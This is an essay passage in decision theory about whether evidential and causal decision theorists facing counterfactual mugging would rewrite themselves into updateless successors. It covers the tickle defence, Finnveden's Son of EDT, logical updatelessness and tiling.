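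The agent's reasoning is self-fulfilling. The agent concludes that it should install the paying policy because doing so would indicate that Omega predicted payment, and Omega predicted payment because it foresaw that the agent would reach this conclusion. If a flaw in the agent's reasoning were going to make it refuse, an equally good Omega would have foreseen that too. So the agent can take a to be high for both policies before choosing between them.

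The argument fails if Omega ignores the switch on Tuesday. Suppose Omega identifies the agent's decision theory from the scan and bases its prediction only on the fact that EDT agents refuse after tails. It then predicts refusal for every EDT agent, including those that later install the paying policy. An agent that knew this would not treat its switch as evidence about the prediction, so it would install the refusing policy, which saves it $50 in expectation.

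Omega can foresee the switch without a perfect copy of the agent. According to *Notes on can you control the past*, it is enough for Omega to reason accurately about the result of the agent's decision algorithm. The notes describe Omega's little sister, Omicron, who can't work out what a person will draw on a whiteboard but can easily work out whether they will take one box. The EDT agent's choice on Tuesday depends on a few lines of arithmetic, so a predictor like Omicron could foresee it without knowing much else about the agent.

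An EDT agent with different beliefs may also find that events fit its reasoning. Suppose it is convinced, wrongly, that its choice is no evidence about the prediction. It installs the refusing policy, Omega foresees this, and the agent gets nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails. A single game gives it no reason to abandon its belief, since it expected nothing on tails anyway and may have thought a prize on heads unlikely. Stastny is therefore right to say that Son of EDT "can" reason itself into paying, since EDT recommends the paying policy only to an agent that believes its choice and the prediction are sufficiently correlated.

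The agent must also be uncertain about what it will do. EDT values an act by conditioning on it, and an agent can't condition on an act it gives probability zero. If the agent were certain that it would install the paying policy, it couldn't calculate the value of refusing. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model of the world to give every available act positive probability.

Omega's ability to predict the agent also separates this case from those in other work on what EDT agents turn themselves into. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden gives two reasons why an agent might expect its cooperation to correlate with another agent's. The two may be similar enough to reason alike, or the other may be predicting what the agent does. Finnveden's analysis of Son of EDT assumes that no one makes such predictions. Our EDT agent relies on prediction alone,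 since Omega doesn't face a choice like the agent's.

### Deciding to switch and handing over the money

When the switch comes after the prediction in counterfactual mugging, an EDT agent decides on Tuesday to install a policy, and its successor hands over the $100 on Wednesday because the policy requires it. An EDT agent that had not switched would refuse on Wednesday.

The agent doesn't need to have heard of Omega when it switches. Stastny points out that it can make a general commitment to act in whatever way it would have wanted to commit to if it had known about the problem. If Omega appears on Wednesday and explains that it made its prediction on Monday, the successor works out what its parent would have chosen on Tuesday and does that.

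Merely resolving to pay would not have the same effect. If the agent resolves on Tuesday to pay but remains an EDT agent, it will reconsider on Wednesday and keep its money. Omega can foresee this too, so the resolution is not evidence that Omega predicted payment. The agent has to do something on Tuesday that will still control its behavior after it sees tails.

If Omega is right 99% of the time, an agent that doesn't switch can expect $50, because it will refuse on tails and Omega probably foresaw this. Switching raises the expected value to $4,900, so the agent would pay up to $4,850 for the ability to switch. If the switch works only with probability k, and Omega foresees its failure as reliably as anything else, the gain is k × $4,850, so a switch that works half the time is still worth $2,425.

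Instead of rewriting itself, the EDT agent could sign Nesov's contract on Tuesday. Unlike a CDT agent, it would not want to cancel the contract before learning how the coin landed, because cancelling would be evidence that Omega had predicted refusal. After learning that the coin landed tails, it would pay to be released, just as a CDT agent would, so the contract helps only if nobody will sell it a release.

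EDT agents don't need contracts like this in Newcomb's problem. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent can spend $300,000 on a contract that will cost it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The EDT agent declines because it would take one box anyway, and it expects $990,000 without the contract and $700,000 with it. A CDT agent signs if the prediction hasn't been made yet, since it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without it. Once the prediction has been made, the CDT agent declines too.

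In counterfactual mugging, once the prediction has been made, an EDT agent wants to commit itself to paying, but a CDT agent does not. The EDT agent needs the commitment because Omega asks for money only after revealing that the coin landed tails. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box without a commitment because it chooses before seeing what the box contains.

### Conditioning on an act or on a whole policy

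Everitt and colleagues define two versions of EDT for an agent that makes several choices in a row. The action-evidential version conditions on what has happened so far and on the agent's next act. The policy-evidential version conditions on everything the agent's policy would have it do from now on. CDT doesn't divide this way, because a CDT agent doesn't treat its future acts as evidence about the present.

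Both versions allow only time-consistent policies, meaning policies that the agent would still follow when each later choice arrived. A variant of Newcomb's problem shows why this matters. The agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. These are the values of four of the agent's policies:

| Policy | Action-evidential value | Policy-evidential value |
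|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 |
| Look, then take both boxes | $501,000 | $11,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Don't look, take both boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |

The top row resembles counterfactual mugging. Deciding to look in the box is no evidence about what it contains, so the action-evidential version gives a 50% chance that the box is full. The policy-evidential version also takes into account that the agent will go on to take one box, which makes the box 99% likely to be full. But the agent wouldn't keep to this policy, because whether it saw a full box or an empty one, it would gain $1,000 by taking both. An agent following either version therefore refuses to look.

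An EDT agent that can't switch has a similar difficulty with Omega. It can plan on Tuesday to pay on tails, but all it does on Tuesday is wait, and it would also wait if it planned to refuse. The action-evidential version therefore assigns the same probability, r, to a prediction of payment under both plans, so refusing comes out $50 better, exactly as for a CDT agent.

Conditioning on the whole policy doesn't make the plan work. Formally, this means excluding every possible history in which the agent acts against the policy. When the coin lands heads, Omega never asks for money, so the agent can't act against a policy of paying on tails. All the heads histories therefore remain, and the probability, given heads, that Omega predicted payment doesn't change. Time consistency also rules out the plan, because the agent would refuse to pay once it saw tails.

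A binding switch changes the calculation because installing a policy is an act, which the agent performs on Tuesday whether the coin landed heads or tails. The act can therefore be evidence about the prediction in the heads histories, where the prize depends on that prediction. The payment on tails then follows automatically, so the agent has only one decision to make, and for a single decision the two versions of EDT coincide.

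## What must the evidential decision theorist not know when it switches?

On Tuesday the EDT agent knows neither how the coin landed nor what Omega predicted. Suppose that, before the agent switches, someone tells it the result of the toss or Omega publishes its prediction.

If the agent learns that the coin landed tails, its payoff no longer depends on the prediction, so EDT and CDT agents both build successors that refuse to pay.

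If the agent learns that the coin landed heads, Omega will never ask it for money, so the paying policy costs it nothing. Installing that policy is also evidence that Omega predicted the agent would pay. If Omega is right 99% of the time, the EDT agent expects $9,900 if it installs the paying policy and $100 if it installs the refusing policy, so it installs the paying policy. A CDT agent expects $10,000 × r from either policy, where r is the probability it assigns to Omega having predicted payment. It is therefore indifferent, and a one-cent difference in the cost of rewriting itself would determine which policy it installs.

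### How likely heads has to be

News about the coin may be less than conclusive. Let h be the agent's credence in heads when it switches, and suppose that Omega is equally accurate however the coin falls. For an EDT agent, the two policies are worth

V(pay) = 10,000ha − 100(1 − h)

V(refuse) = 10,000h(1 − a)

so paying is better when

10,000h(2a − 1) > 100(1 − h)

The left side is the extra prize money that the agent expects if it installs the paying policy, and the right side is what it expects to hand over. Solving for h gives

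h > 1 / (1 + 100(2a − 1))

| Omega's accuracy, a | Credence in heads above which EDT pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% |
| 99% | 1.01% |
| 75% | 1.96% |
| 60% | 4.76% |
| 51% | 33.3% |
| 50.5% | 50% |

The bottom row is the accuracy threshold for an agent that thinks heads and tails equally likely. With a better predictor, the agent can be nearly sure of tails and still pay. If a friend who reports coin tosses correctly 95% of the time tells the agent that this one landed tails, heads is only 5% likely. But with a 99% accurate Omega, the paying policy is worth $400 and the refusing policy $5. The EDT agent would refuse only if the friend's reports were at least about 99% accurate.

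For a CDT agent, refusing is better by 100(1 − h) dollars, which is $95 after the friend's report. The difference disappears only when the agent is certain of heads.

### What would have happened on tails

Omega rewards agents that would pay on tails. An agent that learns of heads before it switches may not qualify, even if its new policy is to pay on tails, because on tails it would have heard "tails" first and built a successor that refuses. Whether the paying policy is good news therefore depends on how Omega works out what would have happened on tails.

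Omega might foresee which policy the agent will be running on Wednesday and predict what that policy does on tails. Installing the paying policy is then evidence that Omega predicted payment, as the figures above assume. Alternatively, Omega might simulate all of Tuesday as it would have gone on tails, including the news of the coin's result. It would then predict refusal whatever the agent installs after hearing "heads," and the EDT agent would be as indifferent as the CDT agent.

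The post *Doubts about Updatelessness* describes the same division in a version of the game that replaces the coin toss with a distant digit of a mathematical constant. A powerful enough agent can calculate this digit before the game. An agent that knows the digit can profit by rewriting itself if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. It gets nothing if Omega reasons that, had the digit been different, the agent would have seen this in time and rewritten itself to refuse.

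Whether an EDT agent wants to learn the coin's result early depends on the kind of Omega it faces. Suppose that on Monday the agent expects to hear the result before it switches. If Omega examines only the installed policy, the agent will collect $9,900 on average after heads and pay nothing after tails. Its expected gain is $4,950, which is $50 more than if it switched without knowing the result. If Omega works through the whole of Tuesday, the agent can expect only $50, and it would pay up to $4,850 not to be told. Nesov's wording fits the second Omega better, because the prize is for agents that really would pay.

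Partial information can help the agent if Omega holds it fixed. In another example from *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the prize is $2 and the price $1, and the agent can look at a signal before choosing its policy. One signal makes the winning result 75% likely and the other 25%. An agent that always pays expects $0.50. An agent that looks and pays only after the favourable signal expects $0.625, if Omega imagines the losing case with the same signal. If Omega would change the signal along with the result, the agent does better to choose its policy before looking. With Nesov's stakes, such a signal would make no difference, because even a 25% chance of heads is far above the 1% threshold.

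### When Omega publishes its prediction

Now suppose that the agent still doesn't know how the coin fell, but Omega has published what it predicted.

| Omega's published prediction | Install "pay" | Install "refuse" |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Refusal | −$50 | $0 |

These are the CDT agent's values with r set to 1 or 0, and the EDT agent now shares them. Its choice is no evidence about a prediction it has already read, so it builds a refuser and saves $50 in expectation. If it also knows that the coin landed heads, the policies are worth the same and both agents are indifferent between them.

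An evidential decision theorist that knows the prediction will refuse to pay, because its choice gives it no further evidence about the prediction. It will also refuse if it knows only that the coin fell tails. Its choice is then still evidence about the prediction, but no money depends on the prediction after tails.

A leak would have to be extremely reliable to have the same effect as publication. Suppose a leak indicates that Omega predicted refusal, and both the leak and Omega are right 99% of the time. If the agent installs the paying policy, that evidence and the leak cancel out, so the chance that Omega predicted payment is 50%. If it installs the refusing policy, the chance is about 0.01%. Paying is worthwhile if it raises this chance by more than one percentage point, so the agent still pays. The leak would have to be right about 99.99% of the time for the agent to refuse. This assumes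 that the leak depends on the agent's choice only through the prediction.

An agent could also decide to do the opposite of whatever Omega published, and no predictor could be accurate about such an agent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid this problem by having the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to one particular observation. In this case, Omega would publish "payment" only if it predicted that the agent would install the paying policy after reading that word. An EDT agent would not install it, so an accurate Omega nearly always publishes "refusal," and the agent usually wins nothing.

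### Transparent boxes and a ride already given

MacDermott and colleagues use this device in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take that box alone. In their graph of the problem, the agent's decision rule influences both its decision and the prediction. In the ordinary problem, an EDT agent's decision is evidence about its rule, and therefore about the prediction and the money. When the boxes are transparent, the agent already knows what the prediction was, so its decision gives it no further evidence about either. The options then differ only by the extra $1,000, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

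With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, such agents expect only $11,000. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that either kind of agent could raise this to $990,010 by binding itself beforehand to take one box if the second box was full. An EDT agent can expect the same increase if it binds itself after the predictor has filled the box but before looking. A CDT agent at that point would bind itself to take both boxes, because it expects to get $1,000 more that way if the second box is full. Once they have looked, neither agent wants to bind itself to take one box unless it suspects that it is inside the predictor's simulation. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* raises this possibility.

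Some philosophers think that taking both boxes is correct when their contents are visible. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a theory closely related to UDT, counts taking only one transparent box among that theory's "insane recommendations." This objection concerns an agent that can see the money, so it doesn't apply in the same way to an EDT agent that switches before looking and doesn't yet know what it would be giving up.

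In Parfit's hitchhiker, the hitchhiker learns the prediction by getting the ride. Suppose a hitchhiker who has made no commitment becomes an EDT agent halfway to the city. It already knows that the driver judged it trustworthy, so paying would cost $1,000 and give it no evidence of any benefit. If it rewrites itself in the car, it will build an agent that refuses to pay.

An EDT agent in the desert would act differently if it could rewrite itself after the driver had studied its face but before the driver announced a decision. Let L be the dollar value it places on survival, and suppose again that the driver is right 99% of the time. Installing the paying policy is worth 0.99(L − 1,000) and installing the refusing policy is worth 0.01L, so the agent commits itself to paying if L is more than about $1,010. A CDT agent at the same moment commits itself to refusing, because it cannot change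 the judgement the driver has already formed, and the paying policy will cost $1,000 if that judgement was favourable. The driver's judgement comes before the switch in both the desert and the car, but the EDT agent knows the judgement only in the car.

### What Omega could have known on Monday

Even if the agent knows neither the result of the coin flip nor the prediction, it may have no reason to pay. Its choice is evidence about the prediction only if Omega had access to whatever determines that choice.

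Suppose that Omega read the agent's source code, that the code fully determines the switch, and that Omega could foresee everything the agent would experience on Tuesday. Then the agent's choice and Omega's prediction result from the same calculation, unless one of them made a mistake. The agent can have a complete copy of its code without knowing the result, because it has to compare the policies to find out, which is also how it decides. Until it has finished, its choice remains evidence about the prediction.

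Now suppose that Omega only scanned the agent, and that a later chance event might decide which policy the agent installs. Let e be the probability that it does, with even odds for each policy. Otherwise, the state Omega scanned decides the policy. If the agent initially thinks that predictions of payment and refusal are equally likely, the probability of a prediction of payment is 1 − e/2 given the paying policy and e/2 given the refusing policy. These probabilities differ by 1 − e, so an EDT agent pays unless e is at least 99%.

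The agent might also know that something Omega could not foresee has influenced it. Suppose it opened a book at random on Tuesday and found the argument for switching, and would otherwise have stayed an ordinary EDT agent and refused to pay on tails. Omega, unable to foresee this, predicted refusal. If the agent knows this history, it expects Omega to have predicted refusal whichever policy the agent installs, so the argument in the book gives it no reason to pay.

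### The tickle defence

The agent's knowledge about itself could have the same effect as reading the prediction. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed this idea in the early 1980s to show that EDT, properly applied, agrees with CDT in Newcomb's problem. Philosophers call his argument the "tickle defence."

The usual illustration involves a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless. A simple application of EDT advises against smoking because smoking is evidence of the gene. But suppose the gene leads people to smoke only by giving them a craving. Someone who notices the craving, or "tickle," already has that evidence. The craving screens off the act from the gene, meaning that smoking provides no further evidence of the gene, so EDT permits it.

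Eells argued that a rational agent always has a tickle available, namely knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument formally. Let C be a common cause of the agent's act A and the state of the world S, and let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. A rational agent's act depends on C only through those beliefs and desires, so

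P(A | T, C) = P(A | T, not C)

If the agent knows T, its act is independent of C. Independence works in both directions, so C is independent of the act as well. Since the act was evidence about S only because it was evidence about C, this gives

P(S | A, T) = P(S | T)

In our case, C is the state that Omega found on Monday, A is installing the paying policy, and S is a prediction of payment. If the EDT agent knows T, it assigns S the same probability under both policies, as a CDT agent always does after the scan. So the EDT agent, like the CDT agent, installs the refusing policy to save $50.

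This happens only if Omega knows nothing relevant about the choice beyond T. Suppose that 1,000 agents have the same beliefs and desires, and that 990 of them install the paying policy while ten refuse because of a reasoning error. If Omega looked only at their beliefs and desires, it predicted payment for all 1,000, and an agent that knows it belongs to this group learns nothing about the prediction from its own choice. If Omega could also foresee the errors, it predicted refusal for the ten, so an agent's choice is evidence about the prediction even after the agent has examined its own beliefs and desires.

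If Omega never errs, the probability that it predicted payment is 1 given the paying policy and 0 given the refusing policy, whatever else the agent knows about itself. Self-knowledge can remove this difference only by making the agent certain which policy it will install, and then EDT can't evaluate the other one. Some designs prevent this certainty by making the agent do something else if it ever proves what it will do. Such an agent can't use the tickle defence against a perfect predictor.

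### Thinking until the evidence runs out

Eells did not fully explain how an agent comes to know its own beliefs and desires. Richard Jeffrey suggested that they become clear at the end of deliberation. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) examines whether deliberation would lead an EDT agent to take both boxes.

An earlier model by Brian Skyrms suggests that it might not. In it, the agent becomes more confident that it will choose whichever option currently looks better. As its confidence grows, it also learns more about itself, so its choice becomes weaker evidence about the prediction. An agent deciding on Tuesday whether to install the paying policy might begin undecided, with a gap of 98 percentage points between the two conditional probabilities. Paying looks better, so the agent becomes more confident that it will pay, and the gap shrinks. When the gap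 reaches one point, the policies have equal value and deliberation stops, with the agent nearly certain that it will pay. If it had begun nearly certain that it would refuse, it would have ended by refusing.

Huttegger argues that the agent shouldn't stop deliberating just because the options are equally good, since it could still learn something about itself. In his model, the gap continues to close, refusing becomes slightly better, and the agent reverses course and becomes certain that it will refuse. Khan calculates the turning point for every problem with the same structure as Newcomb's by dividing the guaranteed gain from the option that is better whatever the predictor did by the value of a favourable prediction. For a late switch, this is $50 divided by $5,000, or one percentage point. Any deliberation that closes the gap completely has to pass this point, so it ends in refusal.

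Huttegger accepts that the gap may stay open if the agent believes the predictor knows more about how it makes decisions than the agent does. He says that an agent acts "with integrity" if its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it accepts. On his account, an agent whose choice is still evidence about the prediction after full deliberation doesn't see itself as acting with integrity, because it thinks hidden factors are influencing it. He finds the agent's position uncomfortable but not irrational.

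An EDT agent facing Omega could well be in that position. The agent has a day to examine itself, while Omega has a scan and an excellent record of predicting similar agents. The agent may reasonably think that Omega can foresee errors and habits of reasoning that the agent can't detect in itself. But if the agent has learned everything about itself that Omega used to make its prediction, it should refuse.

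### Objections to the tickle defence

David Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge, but he thought that decision theory should also advise agents who fall short of this. Huttegger replies that a comparison of two theories should consider the best version of each. His reply is reasonable if we want to know whether EDT and CDT ultimately agree. But to work out what an agent with limited self-knowledge will build on Tuesday, we need the probabilities the agent actually has.

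*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) objects that the tickle defence solves Newcomb's problem only by dismissing it, because an agent with the required self-knowledge no longer believes the conditional probabilities that define the problem. The objection also applies to the late switch. We assumed that Omega was 99% likely to be right given either policy, and an agent whose self-knowledge screens off its choice can't believe this. The tickle defence therefore identifies agents to whom the calculation in favour of paying doesn't apply, without showing that the calculation was wrong.

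The agent also can't justify refusing just by reasoning that it is the sort of agent that pays, that Omega knows this, and that refusing therefore won't change the odds. An accurate Omega would have foreseen that reasoning too, so the agent needs grounds for thinking that its refusal would be a departure from its usual behavior that Omega failed to predict.

Khan instead objects that the tickle defence doesn't make EDT and CDT agree in every problem. In Death in Damascus, Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting in the predicted city. The traveller values survival at 10 and would lose 1 by fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo. Khan adapts Huttegger's model so that the two conditional probabilities move towards their average. The traveller then ends up certain to stay or certain to flee, depending on her initial beliefs, whereas one version of CDT recommends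 fleeing with probability 0.474. This counts against the tickle defence as a general way to reconcile the theories, but it doesn't affect the late switch, where refusing is better by $50 whatever Omega predicted.

### The order of events and the agent's knowledge

The table below shows which policy each kind of agent installs, given Nesov's stakes and a 99% accurate Omega. "Either" means the policies have equal expected value. Unless a row says otherwise, the agent doesn't know the outcome of the coin flip or the prediction, and it treats its choice as evidence about what Omega predicted.

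| When the agent switches | What it knows at the switch | CDT installs | EDT installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Omega gets its information | Nothing about the coin | pay | pay |
| After the prediction | Nothing about the coin or the prediction | refuse | pay |
| After the prediction | Heads is unlikely, but more than about 1% likely | refuse | pay |
| After the prediction | The coin landed tails | refuse | refuse |
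| After the prediction | The coin landed heads, and Omega examines only the installed policy | either | pay |
| After the prediction | The coin landed heads, and Omega works out what the agent would have installed on tails | either | either |
| After the prediction | What Omega predicted, but not how the coin fell | refuse | refuse |
| After the prediction | What Omega predicted, and that the coin landed heads | either | either |
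| After the prediction | Enough about itself to screen off its choice from the prediction | refuse | refuse |
| After the prediction | Omega could not foresee what led it to consider switching, and predicted refusal | refuse | refuse |

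## Is the agent that EDT turns itself into the same as updateless EDT?

An EDT agent that switches on Tuesday builds a successor that pays Omega, and an EDT agent that had been updateless all along would also pay. Finnveden argues that the successor, Son of EDT, is still not the same as updateless EDT. The two behave differently when the successor's action is evidence about something but the parent's choice of successor is not evidence about it.

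Finnveden uses "updateless EDT" to mean an agent that keeps the beliefs of an earlier self and, when it has to act, takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. An EDT agent choosing a successor uses the same beliefs but conditions on its choice of successor instead of on the act.

### Alice and Bob choose their successors

In Finnveden's example, Alice and Bob each deploy a successor, and the successors then play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Each parent can deploy either a program that always defects by keeping its dollar or an updateless EDT agent with the parent's beliefs and utilities.

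Alice is almost certain that two updateless agents would act alike. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either design. She believes that her own choice of design gives her no evidence about Bob's choice or about what any successor of his will do. Neither the parents nor the successors observe anything about the other side.

If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will cooperate. Cooperating costs it $1, but there is a 50% chance that Bob deployed an updateless agent, which would then almost certainly cooperate too. Cooperating is therefore worth about ½ × $10 − $1 = $4. If Alice's agent defects, Bob's successor almost certainly defects as well, whichever design Bob chose, so defecting is worth about $0.

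Alice can follow this reasoning. She concludes that an updateless agent on Bob's side would cooperate, and that her side has a 50% chance of receiving $10 whatever she deploys.

| | Alice deploys the updateless agent | Alice deploys the defector |
|---|---|---|
| Bob deploys the updateless agent | +$9 | +$10 |
| Bob deploys the defector | −$1 | $0 |
| Expected value for Alice | $4 | $5 |

Alice deploys the defector because it saves her $1. She and the updateless agent both use EDT with her beliefs, but the updateless agent conditions on its own cooperation, which is strong evidence that its counterpart cooperates too, while Alice conditions on deploying an agent that cooperates, which is no evidence about Bob's side.

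If Bob reasons in the same way, both end up with nothing, although two updateless agents would have gained $9 each. Alice may regret this, but she doesn't think her choice has any bearing on what Bob does. Suppose instead she thinks that her deploying the updateless agent raises the probability that Bob deploys one by d. Deploying it then brings in an extra $10 × d in expectation and costs $1, so she deploys it if d is above 0.1.

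### Acting on the parent's correlations

Finnveden suspects that the example generalises, and that an EDT agent wants its successor to base cooperation on the parent's correlations with other agents, not the successor's own. Son of EDT would then give nothing to an agent that reasons as it does if the parent's choice was no evidence about that agent's. It would also keep helping agents whose choices were correlated with its parent's, even after it had changed so much that its own choices were no longer evidence about theirs.

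Such a successor still learns from experience. Alice might be sure that her decision correlates with those of certain algorithms but not know whether Bob uses one of them. Her successor would want to find out, and would help Bob only if the correlation turned out strong enough. But the successor must not update on Alice's decision. If it did, nobody else's choice could make that decision more or less likely, so every correlation with it would disappear.

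Such correlations can also be one-way, so Alice may see her choice as evidence about Bob's even if Bob doesn't see his as evidence about hers. Finnveden imagines three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice's choice raises her probability that Bob will choose the same way by 50 percentage points. Bob believes the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice, but none of them sees any correlation in the other direction.

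If Alice sends money to Bob, this suggests that Bob will send money to Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If she sends money to Carol, this suggests that Bob will send money to Alice, so her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Alice therefore helps Carol, who regards her own choice as evidence about Alice's, and Bob and Carol choose whom to help in the same way. A successor built by Alice would look for agents who, like Carol, could have seen their own choices as evidence about what Alice would do.

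### When one of the agents is a predictor

These results depend on what Finnveden calls the "no prediction" assumption. Let O be anything that Bob might observe, apart from his own choice and its effects, and let X and Y be any two acts open to Alice. The assumption is that, by Alice's beliefs,

P(O | Alice does X) = P(O | Alice does Y)

Bob therefore can't observe anything that correlates with Alice's act, whereas Omega's scan on Monday is such an observation. Finnveden warns that predictors complicate matters, and notes that if Alice and Bob could each see what the other had deployed, they would do much better deploying updateless agents than defectors. So Alice's preference for a defector is no reason to expect Son of EDT to refuse Omega.

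Even when the switch comes after the prediction, the parent's correlations determine whether its successor pays. On Tuesday, the parent chooses to build a successor that will pay, because that choice is evidence about the prediction. It doesn't matter whether the successor regards its own payment on Wednesday as evidence of anything.

The two agents would differ with a different Omega. Suppose an updateless EDT program is available for the agent to install, and on Monday Omega studied only this program. Omega assumed the agent would install it, and predicted payment if it found that the program would pay. Omega is right about the program 99% of the time.

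Once installed, the program treats its own paying as evidence that Omega predicted payment. It values paying at $4,900 and refusing at $50, as in the ordinary late switch, so it pays. The parent EDT agent can work this out on Tuesday, so it is 99% sure that Omega predicted payment, whatever it installs. Installing the program is then worth $4,900, and installing a refuser $4,950. It therefore installs the refuser and saves $50 in expectation, just as Alice saved her dollar.

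This Omega does not reliably predict the agent, because it never considered that the agent might install something else. The case is therefore not an instance of Nesov's problem. If Omega predicts the agent itself, and the agent switches before learning anything about the coin or the prediction, both Son of EDT and updateless EDT pay.

In an online discussion of Finnveden's argument, one participant replied that the counterexample works only if the choice to build a successor has different correlations from the successor's later act. Arguments for UDT usually assume that the environment responds to the policy an agent follows, not to how the agent arrived at it. Under that assumption, committing to an act on Tuesday and performing it on Wednesday should have the same correlations, and Alice's situation can't arise.

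The other side agreed that this assumption would rule out the counterexample but doubted that it is generally true. A person who programs an AI to take some action is making a very different decision from a superintelligence that considers the same action a thousand years later, and each decision probably correlates mostly with those of other agents of the same kind. This doubt is reasonable when parent and successor differ this much, but the assumption is much more likely to hold for an agent that does the same short calculation on two consecutive days.

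### What the successor keeps from the moment of the switch

Son of EDT also differs from an agent that has always been updateless, because it keeps what its parent knew at the switch. If the parent had already seen a coin land tails, Son of EDT never gives heads any weight in that game.

In another exchange, about counterfactual mugging itself, one participant observed that even an agent built on UDT refuses to pay if its prior already includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Only a parent that knew this would have a motive to build such an agent. So when an ordinary agent makes itself updateless, the switch determines which of Omega's offers it will accept from then on.

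Son of CDT keeps its parent's knowledge too, but it also treats as fixed whatever its parent could no longer cause. To compare the agents, suppose Omega plays four separate games with an agent that switches on Tuesday. In each game, the coin lands tails and Omega asks for $100 on Thursday. The agent never learns the predictions, and the policies in the last column are based on beliefs from birth that give each coin even odds.

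| When Omega scanned the agent | What the agent knew about the coin on Tuesday | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | EDT updateless from birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | It landed tails | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Monday | Nothing | refuses | pays | pays |
| Wednesday | It landed tails | refuses | refuses | pays |
| Wednesday | Nothing | pays | pays | pays |

Only the second game, which is the late switch, separates the two Sons.

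The parent's knowledge can have a lasting effect even if it is inconclusive. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes a version in which the price is $10, the prize is $100 and the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If these suggest a 95% chance of the losing side, on which Omega asks for money, an EDT agent building its successor expects a policy of paying to cost $9.50 and bring in at most $5, so it builds a successor that refuses to pay.

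An agent that was updateless before the practice flips might do otherwise, depending on how Omega decides the reward. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular flips, the agent should rely on them too, and pay only if the chance of the losing side is below 10/11. If Omega bases the reward on how likely the agent is to pay across all the flips it might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay as it would with a fair coin.

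One critic of self-modifying to become updateless objects that the resulting values are still wrong. The successor cares about every possibility that was open at the switch and ignores those its parent had already ruled out. If two agents with the same goals and initial beliefs switched an hour apart, one just before learning that the coin landed tails and the other just after, they would permanently differ in how they respond to the same request from Omega. The critic would prefer to define an agent's values once for all the situations it might have been in, and have its possible versions cooperate as unrelated agents can, but admits to being confused about how to do this.

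*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, an essay critical of UDT, defends the successor's different treatment of past and future. It argues that powerful agents would choose to become updateless, but "only for future decisions," and have no strong reason to undo what they have already learned. In its example, Omega tosses a coin and offers the agent $10 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays $1,000, but only to an agent that would have turned down the $10. Before the toss, a policy of turning down the $10 has an expected value of $500, and a policy of taking it has an expected value of $5. But if an agent learns that the coin landed tails before it hears about the bargain, its best option seems to be to take the $10.

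The essay is right by the parent's own standard. But the critic objects to using Tuesday's beliefs as the standard, and no calculation that starts from those beliefs can answer that objection.

### Updatelessness about mathematics

An agent can also learn too much by thinking. Suppose Omega replaces the coin with a digit of π that the agent can't calculate on Tuesday but could by Wednesday. To be updateless about the digit, the agent must choose its policy without using the digit's value. But the agent might calculate the digit while searching thoroughly for the best policy.

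One proposal, logical updatelessness, solves this by limiting the search. A version of the agent with little computing power chooses the policy. It treats the results of harder calculations as observations it hasn't made yet, and decides how its later self should respond to each. In practice, it picks a program for the agent to run once the agent has more computing power.

Choosing such a program means choosing a successor. The proposal therefore equates the logically updateless version of a theory X with Son of X, at least for agents that gain computing power over time and can rewrite themselves. It doesn't specify which theory the small agent should use, though people often assume EDT.

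On this view, logically updateless EDT is Son of EDT. This seems to contradict Finnveden, but mostly because the two accounts use "updateless EDT" for different agents. The small agent conditions on its choice of program, as Alice conditions on her choice of design, while Finnveden's updateless agent conditions on its own later act. The two agents act the same way in the digit game if Omega predicts the agent reliably. On Tuesday the agent gives each parity of the digit a probability of one half, so the two policies have the same values as they would with a coin, and it builds an agent that pays.

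A participant in the discussion of this proposal asked how much computing power the small agent should have. With too little, its probabilities may be almost random and it may choose a terrible policy, but with too much, it learns mathematical facts that spoil bargains it would have wanted to make.

Either mistake could stop an EDT agent from paying Omega. With Nesov's stakes and a 99% accurate Omega, the agent turns itself into a payer only if it gives the winning parity a probability above about 1%. Its probability could be lower than that because it has already worked out the digit and knows that it lost, or because it has barely begun to think and gives the winning parity 0.5% for no good reason.

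The participant also foresaw an arms race in which people building such agents would each cut the initial thinking time so that their own agent could commit first. The reply was that researchers could leave the amount of thinking adjustable and try to prove that the agent does well when the amount is high enough. Such a proof would show what a solution could achieve but would not provide one.

### Would an updateless agent leave itself alone?

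CDT and EDT agents have reasons to rewrite themselves, and many supporters of UDT hope that an updateless agent would not. A property "tiles" if agents that have it have no motive to change it. Demski and colleagues prove tiling theorems for two versions of UDT, under assumptions they describe as strong.

UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once. If a policy's expected utility depends only on the agent's outward behavior, then any policy in which the agent rewrites itself has the same expected utility as another that produces the same behavior without rewriting. The agent may therefore be indifferent about rewriting itself, but it never strictly prefers to do so.

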